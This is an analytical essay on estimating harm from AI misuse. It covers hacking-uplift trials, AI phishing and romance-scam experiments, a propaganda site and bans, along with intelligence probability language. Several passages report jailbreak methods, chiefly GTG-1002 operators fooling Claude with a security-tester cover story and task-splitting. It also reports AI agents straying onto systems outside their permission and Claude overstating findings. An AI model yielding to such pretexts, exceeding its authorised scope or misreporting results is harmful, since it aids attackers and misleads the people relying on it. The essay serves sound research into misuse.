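Trials of whether AI helps people hack went out of date within months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In it, 157 people attempted three practice attacks from beginning to end, and half of them could use models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

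On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. It helped novices most with the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. If this holds outside the trial, AI would increase the number of attempts as well as the completion rate, because people who get past the first obstacle are less likely to give up. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the AI users were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

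In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

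The earlier trial's results for people with AI are now too low, but its results for people without AI should still hold, because an unaided novice in 2026 is probably about as good at hacking as one in 2025. Almost none of the unaided participants finished the harder attacks, so c₀ for those attacks is close to zero. If a novice can now have an agent do the work, c₁ could be close to 100%. An old trial can therefore provide the estimate without AI for years, and its result with AI is a rough minimum for newer models, unless those models refuse more.

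That uplift applies to practice systems with known weaknesses and nobody defending them. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more open-ended test, giving people with penetration testing experience eight hours to break into a network. The researchers formed 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running on a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The AI users found more genuine weaknesses, on more machines, and more of them had findings inside the internal network, though someone working without AI got the highest individual score. Working alone, the same agent failed to get a foothold on any internal machine.

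The AI users also strayed much more often onto systems they had no permission to test, which would worry a company that hires testers but not a criminal. The two sets of results are consistent if current agents can handle a simple target alone but still need a capable person for a complicated one. None of these trials had novices use a 2026 agent to attack a network that people were defending, the test that would matter most for estimating harm.

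#### Phishing and romance scams

Phishing trials can measure a real step in a crime, because researchers can email people and count who clicks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) did this with 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails from human experts and 54% for fully automated AI emails. AI seems to have matched the experts, but with about 25 people in each group, the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points. The researchers circulated a version of the study in late 2024, so the models are at least two years old.

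A much larger experiment tested 7,741 employees of a university as part of its security training. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, had AI search the web for each person and write them a personalized email. Of the 3,310 people who were sent one, 10.0% clicked. Generic emails got clicks from 3.7% of recipients when AI wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. A senior researcher wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, and 24.2% of their recipients clicked.

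Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate, but this compares different kinds of people. Most recipients of the generic emails were employees about whom the search had found nothing online. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 employees who had some information online. Their click rate averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups. Compared with this group, personalisation less than doubled the click rate.

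This experiment shows clearly how much depends on the alternative. If the attacker wants to reach the same 3,310 people, the measured rates give roughly these results:

| What the attacker does | Expected clicks | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| AI personalises every email | 330 | About 40 hours on one graphics card |
| Sends everyone a generic email | About 195 | Almost none |
| Personalises every email by hand | About 800 | About 390 hours of expert work |
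| Personalises 100 emails by hand and stops | 24 | About 12 hours of expert work |

An attacker who would otherwise have sent a generic email gains about 135 clicks by using AI, so AI accounts for 41% of the 330 clicks. An attacker who would have stopped after 100 handwritten emails gains over 300. A team that would have written every email by hand gets fewer clicks with AI but saves almost 400 hours, which it could use to target another 3,310 people.

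*AI Goes Phishing*, from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the attack used only simple models that run locally and the staff knew about the training. But the university exempted the emails from its spam filter, which real phishing has to get past. Also, not every click leads to a stolen password, and fewer still lead to a loss.

AI may help more with scams that depend on long conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, a human and an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to chat. The participants didn't know that either was an AI. Each partner eventually asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% agreed when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human did.

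Those percentages represent about 10 people and 4 people. The two partners recommended different apps and gave different reasons, so the apps may explain some of the gap. The participants also had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying, and installing an app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The human partners weren't professional scammers. The trial is decent evidence that AI can do this job about as well as an ordinary person with a script. If so, AI probably affects romance scams mainly by increasing N, because a scammer can run as many AI conversations as they can pay for.

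### A propaganda site before and after AI

Outside the laboratory, researchers occasionally observe an actor as it starts using AI. DC Weekly was a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when they switched to having AI rewrite them. The switch was obvious because some of the published articles still contained the model's notes, one of which credited OpenAI's GPT-3.

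In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site had published before its exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After it began using AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the switch. The researchers excluded the two months just before the switch from the comparison because output had dropped sharply then, which would have exaggerated the effect. The newer articles also covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment with 880 American adults, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

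This design addresses the main weakness of threat reports because it compares the same operation before and after the switch. But Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time. The slow months before the switch could mean the operators were already reorganising, perhaps with new staff or money. There was also more news to cover after Hamas attacked Israel, less than three weeks after the switch. The researchers allowed for this when they studied the site's topics, and it might also have raised the number of articles.

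If AI explains the whole increase, it accounts for 58% of the later articles, but its share of the harm could be very different. Most of the articles were there to make the site look like a real newspaper. The damage came from a dozen or so invented stories the operators planted among them, such as a claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. A site that already looked convincing might have spread the yacht story just as widely with 40% as many articles. It would be better to estimate how many people would have believed the site without the AI-written material, which can't be done from an article count.

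### Building the no-AI world from estimates

Researchers can't run a trial on a foreign spy agency, and few criminals leave such a complete record of their work. For nine kinds of cyberattack, Murray and colleagues instead combined smaller estimates to work out the harm with and without AI. They started from the no-AI baseline described earlier, which consists of the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage.

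They split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a system and then moving through the network. Each step's probability assumes that the attacker has got through the one before:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Suppose an attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20%. Its overall chance of success is 4%. If AI raises the last step's probability to 25%, the overall chance rises to 5%, as in the worked example above.

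To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers described a hacking problem from a standard test and asked experts what each number would be if attackers had an AI able to solve it. Experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from the ranges many times and multiplying them, to produce a spread of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

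With the AI of late 2025, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in phishing by amateurs. They fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable state agencies and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because the estimators gave narrower ranges for the world with AI than the baseline had, which excluded some of the very large losses and lowered the average.

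Critics can fairly object that these estimates multiply judgments by other judgments. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, and their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average. But the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. One human expert gave a number three times lower than the baseline they were shown, apparently without noticing. Multiplication compounds small errors, so if an expert is 20% too high on each of ten steps, the product is about six times too high.

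Murray and colleagues agree that controlled trials would be better where they are possible, but argue that some never will be. They add that a trial can only test existing models, while a government may need to prepare for future ones. Nuclear safety engineers have long relied on expert estimates for similar reasons. Publishing exact numbers also lets critics identify which step they disagree with, which is difficult when a company only calls a risk "high".

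That reply defends the method convincingly, but it doesn't make the totals reliable. The models are most useful for identifying which input matters most, so that researchers can measure it. For instance, someone updating the phishing scenario could replace the guessed click rate with the rates from the university experiment.

### What a ban prevents

A ban cuts off an offender's access to one company's model, so the harm it prevents depends on displacement, meaning the offender's move to another target, method or tool. If every banned scammer immediately switched to an equally good model, bans would prevent almost no harm, however much AI as a whole was causing.

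Displacement usually doesn't cancel out most of the benefit of crime prevention, though criminologists once expected it to. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite in 27%, where crime also fell in places or forms that the measure hadn't covered. When crime did move elsewhere, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction.

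Most of those offenders had to go somewhere else or learn a different crime. Online services are easier to replace. Booters are websites that charge a fee to flood a victim's site with traffic until it stops working. Police in several countries began seizing them in a joint operation in December 2022. Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back under new addresses, typically within a day. The returning sites lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. After a second wave of seizures, all the sites returned and the number of attacks barely changed.

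Banning an AI user is probably weaker than seizing a booter. The police took the tool away from all its customers at once, while a banned AI user can still try the company's competitors. The DC Weekly operation adapted quickly even to public exposure, which is worse than a ban. Wack and colleagues note that within months of the exposure, several sites using identical methods appeared, posing as newspapers in other American cities.

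The share of people who give up after a ban matters more than how long the ban delays the rest. Suppose a provider bans 100 scammers who would each have completed one fraud a month, or 1,200 in total over a year. If 20 quit and the other 80 resume with another model after two weeks, they complete 920 frauds. The ban prevents 280, 240 because scammers quit and 40 because of the delay. If the replacement model also makes the remaining scammers 10% less successful, the number prevented rises to 372. In the terms used earlier for disrupted operations, c_b is 69% to 77% as large as c_a, so crediting the ban with preventing all 1,200 frauds would overstate its effect three- or fourfold.

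How much a banned user loses by switching to another model will vary by crime. In the university phishing experiment, small models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote all the personalised emails, for about three cents each. A ban from Claude or ChatGPT would hardly slow down someone doing the same thing, and no AI company would see them doing it. Hackers would lose more, because the harder practice attacks failed with the chatbots of 2025 but succeeded in under an hour with the agents of 2026. A ban that leaves a hacker with a clearly weaker model could therefore prevent a good deal of harm, for as long as the alternatives stay weaker.

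## How should likelihood and confidence be stated?

An analyst who estimates how much money people lost to a scam, or how much harm a ban prevented, also has to say how sure they are. Providers mostly do this with phrases such as "likely", "may have" and "high confidence", which readers can take to mean very different things. Intelligence agencies have faced the same problem for more than seventy years. Their main remedy is estimative language, a fixed vocabulary in which each phrase stands for a stated range of probability. They often add a confidence level, which rates how well founded a judgment is.

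### From "serious possibility" to a directive

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

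Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to fix the meaning of such phrases. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that nobody could make such fine distinctions with the evidence they had. They ended up with five:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
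| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent wanted analysts to use "possible", "may" and "might" only when they couldn't estimate the odds, and never to strengthen "possible" with a modifier. By that rule, OpenAI's statement that a Cambodian scam network "may" have dealt with hundreds of targets gives no odds, though many readers will probably take it to mean the network did.

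Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that plenty of readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it. Wark's survey from the same year, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), supports both sides. It found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

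In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing two ratings in some reports: a percentage for the chance that a judgment was right, and a letter (A, B or C) for the analyst's confidence in the sources. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that the agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most respondents liked the percentages, but few liked the letters, and the agency dropped the letters that July. People with strong views were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is weak evidence of what the other 622 thought.

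The modern rules came out of a failed US intelligence estimate, issued in October 2002, on Iraq's weapons programmes. The estimate rated confidence without explaining the ratings, according to a National Intelligence University paper written around 2019, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released in 2024. The estimate treated Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes as a sign that it was building centrifuges to enrich uranium. State Department analysts disagreed, and the tubes turned out to be for conventional rockets. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, wrote that the biggest mistake of the analysts behind the estimate was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were.

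In 2004 Congress required regular checks on whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. ODNI, which oversees US intelligence agencies, responded in 2007 with ICD 203, a directive on analytic standards, and replaced it with a fuller version in 2015.

### The seven bands

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and strongly discourages mixing them:

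| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands work better for deciding which of two explanations is right than for estimating expected harm. In the identity N × c × L, a completion rate described as "almost no chance" could be 1% or 5%, and the estimated harm would differ fivefold. The scale also stops at 1%, and some of the most serious kinds of misuse may be much less likely than that, so an analyst should give a number for rare events.

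A report may also rate the analyst's confidence, but ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader of "We have high confidence that the group probably stole the files" can't tell whether the theft is very likely or only somewhat likely. Splitting the statement in two avoids this confusion: "The group probably stole the files. We have high confidence in this judgment because we saw the commands it ran."

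ICD 203 also requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, including any motive those sources have to deceive, and to keep information separate from assumptions and conclusions. They should consider other explanations, say what would follow if a key assumption were wrong, and name future signs that would change their minds.

OpenAI partly did this for the Date Bait romance scam when it said it couldn't check the scammers' figures. To do it fully, OpenAI would also have to state the assumption that the targets in the scammers' daily reports were all real and all different, and warn that the estimate of victims would be too high if they weren't. A matching number of complaints to the Indonesian police would make the estimate more credible.

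Britain and NATO use the same approach with different terms and ranges (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*). The British scale, the probability yardstick, includes "realistic possibility" for odds slightly below even, which is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to abolish. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the yardstick in January 2024, when it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. This judgment gives the probability of an increase but not its size. A 1% rise and a tenfold rise would both have made it correct, so it can't be used to estimate N or L.

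The meaning of "likely" varies between scales. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives its range as 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% for the UN's climate panel. An 85% chance is "likely" in a NATO report but "very likely" in an American one. A company that says it follows intelligence practice needs to specify whose scale it uses.

### Why confidence is the weak part

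ICD 203 assigns numbers to likelihood but not to confidence. It says confidence may depend on the logic behind a judgment, the amount and quality of the source material, and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but it doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low". The university paper that ODNI released found that most agencies used those three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Most reports seemed to use "moderate" by default, which gives readers little information because the rating rarely changes.

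Confidence also overlaps with likelihood, since weak evidence should already have affected the probability. A reader who sees "likely" with "low confidence" and assumes a lower probability may be counting the weak evidence twice.

For example, Anthropic judged with low confidence that the recruiter of Uyghur informants in Syria was a contractor rather than a state agency acting directly. This could mean that a contractor is only slightly more probable than an agency, or that a contractor is much more probable but the evidence is thin. An investigator deciding whether to look into contractors or agencies would want to know which.

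Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), propose replacing the single rating with three separate pieces of information:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far the judgment depends on facts about the case, and how far on what the analyst believed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how much well-informed people could disagree about the probability.
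- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the probability might change if the analyst kept investigating, given the time and resources available.

None of these is the same as the probability itself. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election because rigorous polling shows a tie, or because they know nothing about the race. When President Obama asked how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95% and Morell said 60%. Morell explained that his experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. By the spring of 2011 the evidence was still circumstantial, but there was little reason left to wait, because the CIA had run out of practical ways to learn more and the risk that the people in the compound would leave was growing.

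The university paper calls it nonsensical to judge an event almost certain while having low confidence in that judgment. Friedman and Zeckhauser disagree, and describe a case from 2007. CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush that a Syrian reactor was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence because the agency hadn't found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to attack the reactor. The combination makes sense if an analyst has strong background knowledge but little evidence about the particular case. It should still worry readers, because strong background beliefs also misled the analysts who studied Iraq.

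Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their scheme on 223 national security professionals at the US National War College. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers randomly varied the stated probability (60% or 75% in the rescue) and each of the three kinds of confidence. All four factors affected people's answers. Responsiveness had twice as large an effect on whether people chose to gather more information as on any other question, which is where it should matter most. The effect of reliable evidence on overall support for acting narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the scenarios were short and invented, the study shows that professionals can use these distinctions, but not that doing so would improve their decisions.

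Responsiveness, or how much new information could change an estimate, would be particularly useful to AI providers. Suppose investigators think an account probably belongs to a scammer. If a bank could confirm this tomorrow, it may be worth waiting a day to avoid banning an innocent user. If nobody outside the company has relevant records, waiting only gives the scammer more time.

### How readers interpret the words

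*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people understand ICD 203's terms as intended. The researchers recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports that used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each statement, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the report's writers had meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the words alone, with a link to the table of probability ranges, with the range in a pop-up, or with the range in brackets after the word.

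To score the answers, Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between a reader's range and the official one by the total span of the two ranges. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points, the span is 19, and the score is 53%. Mandel and Irwin objected that this penalises precision. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60%, although their whole range lies inside the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data using the share of the reader's range that fell within the official one.

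| What readers saw | Overlap (Wintle) | Overlap (Mandel and Irwin) | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

By either measure, brackets raised agreement by more than 30 percentage points, while the link raised it by less than 10. Fewer than half of the people with the link clicked it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight statements. A glossary at the back of a threat report would therefore probably not help much. "Unlikely" caused the most trouble of the four terms.

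Because the participants weren't intelligence officials, the experiment is limited evidence about briefings to a president. But the general public is a reasonable test group for threat reports, which anyone can read.

### How accurate are the judgments?

Clear wording also lets someone check later whether the analysts were right. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government unit, taken from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. The unit's analysts had given each forecast a number from 0/10 to 10/10, and subject-matter experts determined what had happened in each case.

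The analysts did very well. In 94% of cases, they gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't, and their stated probabilities explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. They were also underconfident, meaning their probabilities should have been more extreme. Moving the probabilities further from 50% (9/10 to 10/10, 7.5/10 to 9/10, and so on, with matching changes to low probabilities) cut the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

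Those figures exclude the numerical forecasts whose outcomes were too ambiguous to score plainly (about 20%), as well as forecasts that used words like "could" with no number attached. When Mandel and Barnes included these using a rough method, accuracy fell somewhat but was still very good. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and may have avoided questions they couldn't answer. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and again found good accuracy with underconfidence.

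A much larger study found that military and civilian officials were severely overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Some officials had to answer in words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

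Two minutes of reading about earlier groups' overconfidence improved officials' average error score from 0.291 to 0.274, where lower is better. Even so, a person who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have done better, with a score of 0.250.

The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whichever possibility the question named. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. An investigator who asks only whether propaganda reached the public may make the same error, and should also ask how likely it is that it didn't.

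The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Friedman measured quick individual reactions to a survey, while the Canadian analysts wrote reports on their own subject. Threat reports resemble the Canadian reports because investigators spend weeks on a case and colleagues presumably review the text. But providers don't publish numerical probabilities for most of their judgments, and nobody seems to have scored their accuracy, so it's unknown whether a typical "likely" in a threat report is too strong or too weak.

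### Rewriting one sentence

Case GTG-24015 is the one involving four Claude accounts whose users worked for Russian state media. In a single sentence, Anthropic assesses "with high confidence" that the users passed Claude's output to state-owned and state-funded media, and that Russian state-aligned outlets published and broadcast it. The sentence names five outlets, but the published evidence for each is quite different:

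| Outlet | Evidence that it used Claude's text |
|---|---|
| Sputnik Moldova | An exact match on a linked Telegram channel, with about 2,000 views |
| Sputnik Africa | An exact match on its X account |
| RIA Novosti | Headlines with slight variations |
| RT's English-language newsroom | At least one item confirmed on air, presumably by RT |
| Sputnik en Español | A contractor used Claude to write articles for it, but Anthropic shows no match |

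The sentence also gives a confidence level with no likelihood. Many readers will take "high confidence" to mean "very probable", and some may conclude that the propaganda worked. Publication, reach and effect are separate claims that need separate judgments. Based on the published evidence, they could read:

- **Publication:** Russian state-aligned outlets almost certainly (95–99%) published text that Claude wrote. Confidence in this is high, because investigators found identical wording on two outlets' channels and confirmed a broadcast. Sputnik en Español very likely (80–95%) published some too. Confidence in that is only moderate, because there is no matching article.
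- **Reach:** Claude-written items very likely (80–95%) reached more than 10,000 people in total. Confidence is moderate, because established outlets carried the material, but the only audience figure is about 2,000 views for one post.
- **Effect:** It is very unlikely (5–20%) that these items moved any party's share of the vote in Moldova's September 2025 election by a full percentage point, compared with what the same outlets would have published without AI. Confidence is low, because this relies on general research about propaganda and on the fact that the outlets already had professional writers. Nobody has published evidence about how Moldovan readers reacted.

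Anthropic's investigators have seen the accounts and might reasonably choose different bands. The exact matches could also have occurred because a user pasted an already published article into Claude for editing. The investigators could rule this out by comparing the times of the conversation and the post, which they have presumably done.

Only the third claim is about harm, and it has the weakest support. The thresholds of 10,000 people and one percentage point are arbitrary, but without some threshold, no later evidence could show the judgment to be wrong. For example, "influenced the election" could mean that only one person changed their vote.

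### What "no evidence of impact" means

Providers often write that they found no evidence of some effect. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they would have been to find the evidence if the effect had occurred. Let p be the probability of an impact before anyone searched, and d the chance that the search would have detected it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of an impact after finding nothing is

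p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Two investigators could truthfully write "no evidence of impact" when the probabilities of impact are very different. Suppose the probability was 30% before each search. Finding nothing lowers it to about 4% if the search would have detected 90% of impacts, but only to about 28% if the search would have detected 10% of them.

Anthropic's search in the Bangladeshi fake-news case probably resembled the weaker of these two. Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience, but it couldn't identify all the channels that carried the videos, so it could easily have missed a popular one. Anthropic says that it can no longer see influence operations once they go live and has to rely on public sources and other companies' data.

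For fraud, d can be close to zero because providers rarely see payments. "No evidence that anyone paid" would then describe only the provider's records, and readers could learn almost nothing from it about the victims.

The claim about the Kenyan network of fake grassroots accounts has the opposite problem. Anthropic states that the posts failed to reach or influence any real people. That is much stronger than saying it found no sign of real readers, and it would be false if even one real person saw a post. "Very unlikely to have reached more than a few hundred real people" would be easier to defend.

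Providers could fix most of this by describing how they searched. An invented example is: "We searched three platforms for two weeks and found 12 matching videos with 4,000 views between them. We could not search private groups." Readers could then judge how much the search would have missed.

### Should AI companies adopt the standard?

ICD 203 binds only US intelligence agencies, so AI companies don't have to follow it. Their reports currently mix its vocabulary with ordinary prose.

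Adopting the seven bands would take very little effort. Readers could compare one company's "likely" with another's, and analysts estimating harm could use the ranges directly in their calculations. Investigators would also discover their disagreements before publication, which Kent's colleagues failed to do. Vague wording doesn't remove the false precision that the poets worried about, because readers will still have numbers in mind, and those numbers will differ from reader to reader.

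Companies have some fair reasons to hesitate before giving numerical probabilities. If a company stated a 70% chance that a named firm ran a propaganda campaign, the firm might sue, and it would also learn how good the company's evidence was. Percentages can also look like measurements when they are judgments. The Canadian analysts initially resisted numbers for that reason, though Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts got used to them.

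A bigger risk is that companies would use intelligence language to gain credibility without adopting the checks that go with it. ICD 203 requires every agency to review its reports against the standards and to train its analysts every year. It also provides an ombudsman for analysts who think someone has distorted their conclusions. An AI company has a commercial interest in how dangerous its product appears and how well its safeguards seem to work, and no outsider reviews its wording. The intelligence agencies' own checks are also incomplete. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts.

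On balance, companies should use the likelihood terms, with the range in brackets every time, and leave out the confidence levels. "Moderate confidence" still has no agreed meaning after two decades of guidance, and readers learn more from a sentence about the evidence and what might change the judgment.

Companies should also record their probability judgments and score them once the outcome is known, for instance when a court convicts someone or a bank confirms a loss. Many judgments about misuse will never be clearly confirmed or refuted, and those that are will tend to involve serious cases that police investigated. In the meantime, companies could give their investigators a quiz like Friedman's, which took about twenty minutes to run and score for a whole group.

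## What does a full estimate look like for one real case?

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to do most of the hacking in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. The case suits a full estimate because Anthropic gave the number of targets and a rough number of successes, and because outside experts quickly disputed its account.

### What Anthropic reported

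Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a well-resourced group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. Its targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. It says it validated "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts that number at "as many as four".

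The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. They used a software framework to have Claude scout each target, look for weaknesses, break in, collect passwords and copy data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six decisions for each target.

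Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests. The speed is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Anthropic announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. A person couldn't type that fast, but a simple script could send requests at that rate, so the speed shows that the work was automated but not how much of the judgment was Claude's.

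The 80–90% figure also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Anthropic's Jacob Klein says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and that people did it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operators spent 100 hours supervising Claude, and that this was 15% of the work of running the campaign. Claude's 85% would then equal about 570 hours. If people also spent 500 hours building the framework, they did about half of the work on the project. The human share would shrink each time they reused the framework.

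Claude frequently overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. An analyst has to check them too, because a count of break-ins based on Claude's own messages would be too high. Anthropic doesn't explain how it validated the handful of break-ins it counts.

### The dispute over the report

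Kevin Beaumont, who had helped to discredit MIT's ransomware paper, complained that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as server addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have been in their systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This may have protected those partners, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's own account.

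Investigators can publish more than this. In August 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force warned about QTFY, a hacking group linked to a company in Nanjing. Their warning, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*, comes with downloadable files of indicators and a dated list of targets, some of them named.

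Anthropic named no victims, perhaps because it owes them confidentiality. It told The Wall Street Journal that the group had not broken into the US government, but it wouldn't comment on whether the group had tried.

Others suspected a commercial motive. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card calling the affair "a marketing stunt". Anthropic benefits from the story. It argues in its report that the abilities the attackers misused also make Claude crucial for defence, and it later cited the case when it urged Congress to keep advanced chips from China. But much of the account is unflattering, since the attackers fooled Claude with a simple cover story, and a company trying to impress people could have claimed more than a handful of break-ins. The commercial interest is a good reason to discount words like "unprecedented", and perhaps the 80–90%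 figure, but a weaker reason to doubt that any intrusions happened.

In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to give them help that other users can't get. Later evidence counts against this objection. In the UK trial described earlier, refusals slowed novice hackers but often didn't stop them, and Anthropic's 2026 cases include many other people who talked Claude into helping.

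The doubts about novelty have held up better. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports the view that AI agents automate attacks little better than tools hackers have had for decades. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools. Anthropic concedes that the techniques were familiar. The lack of novelty hardly affects whether harm occurred, but it greatly affects how much of the harm can be attributed to AI.

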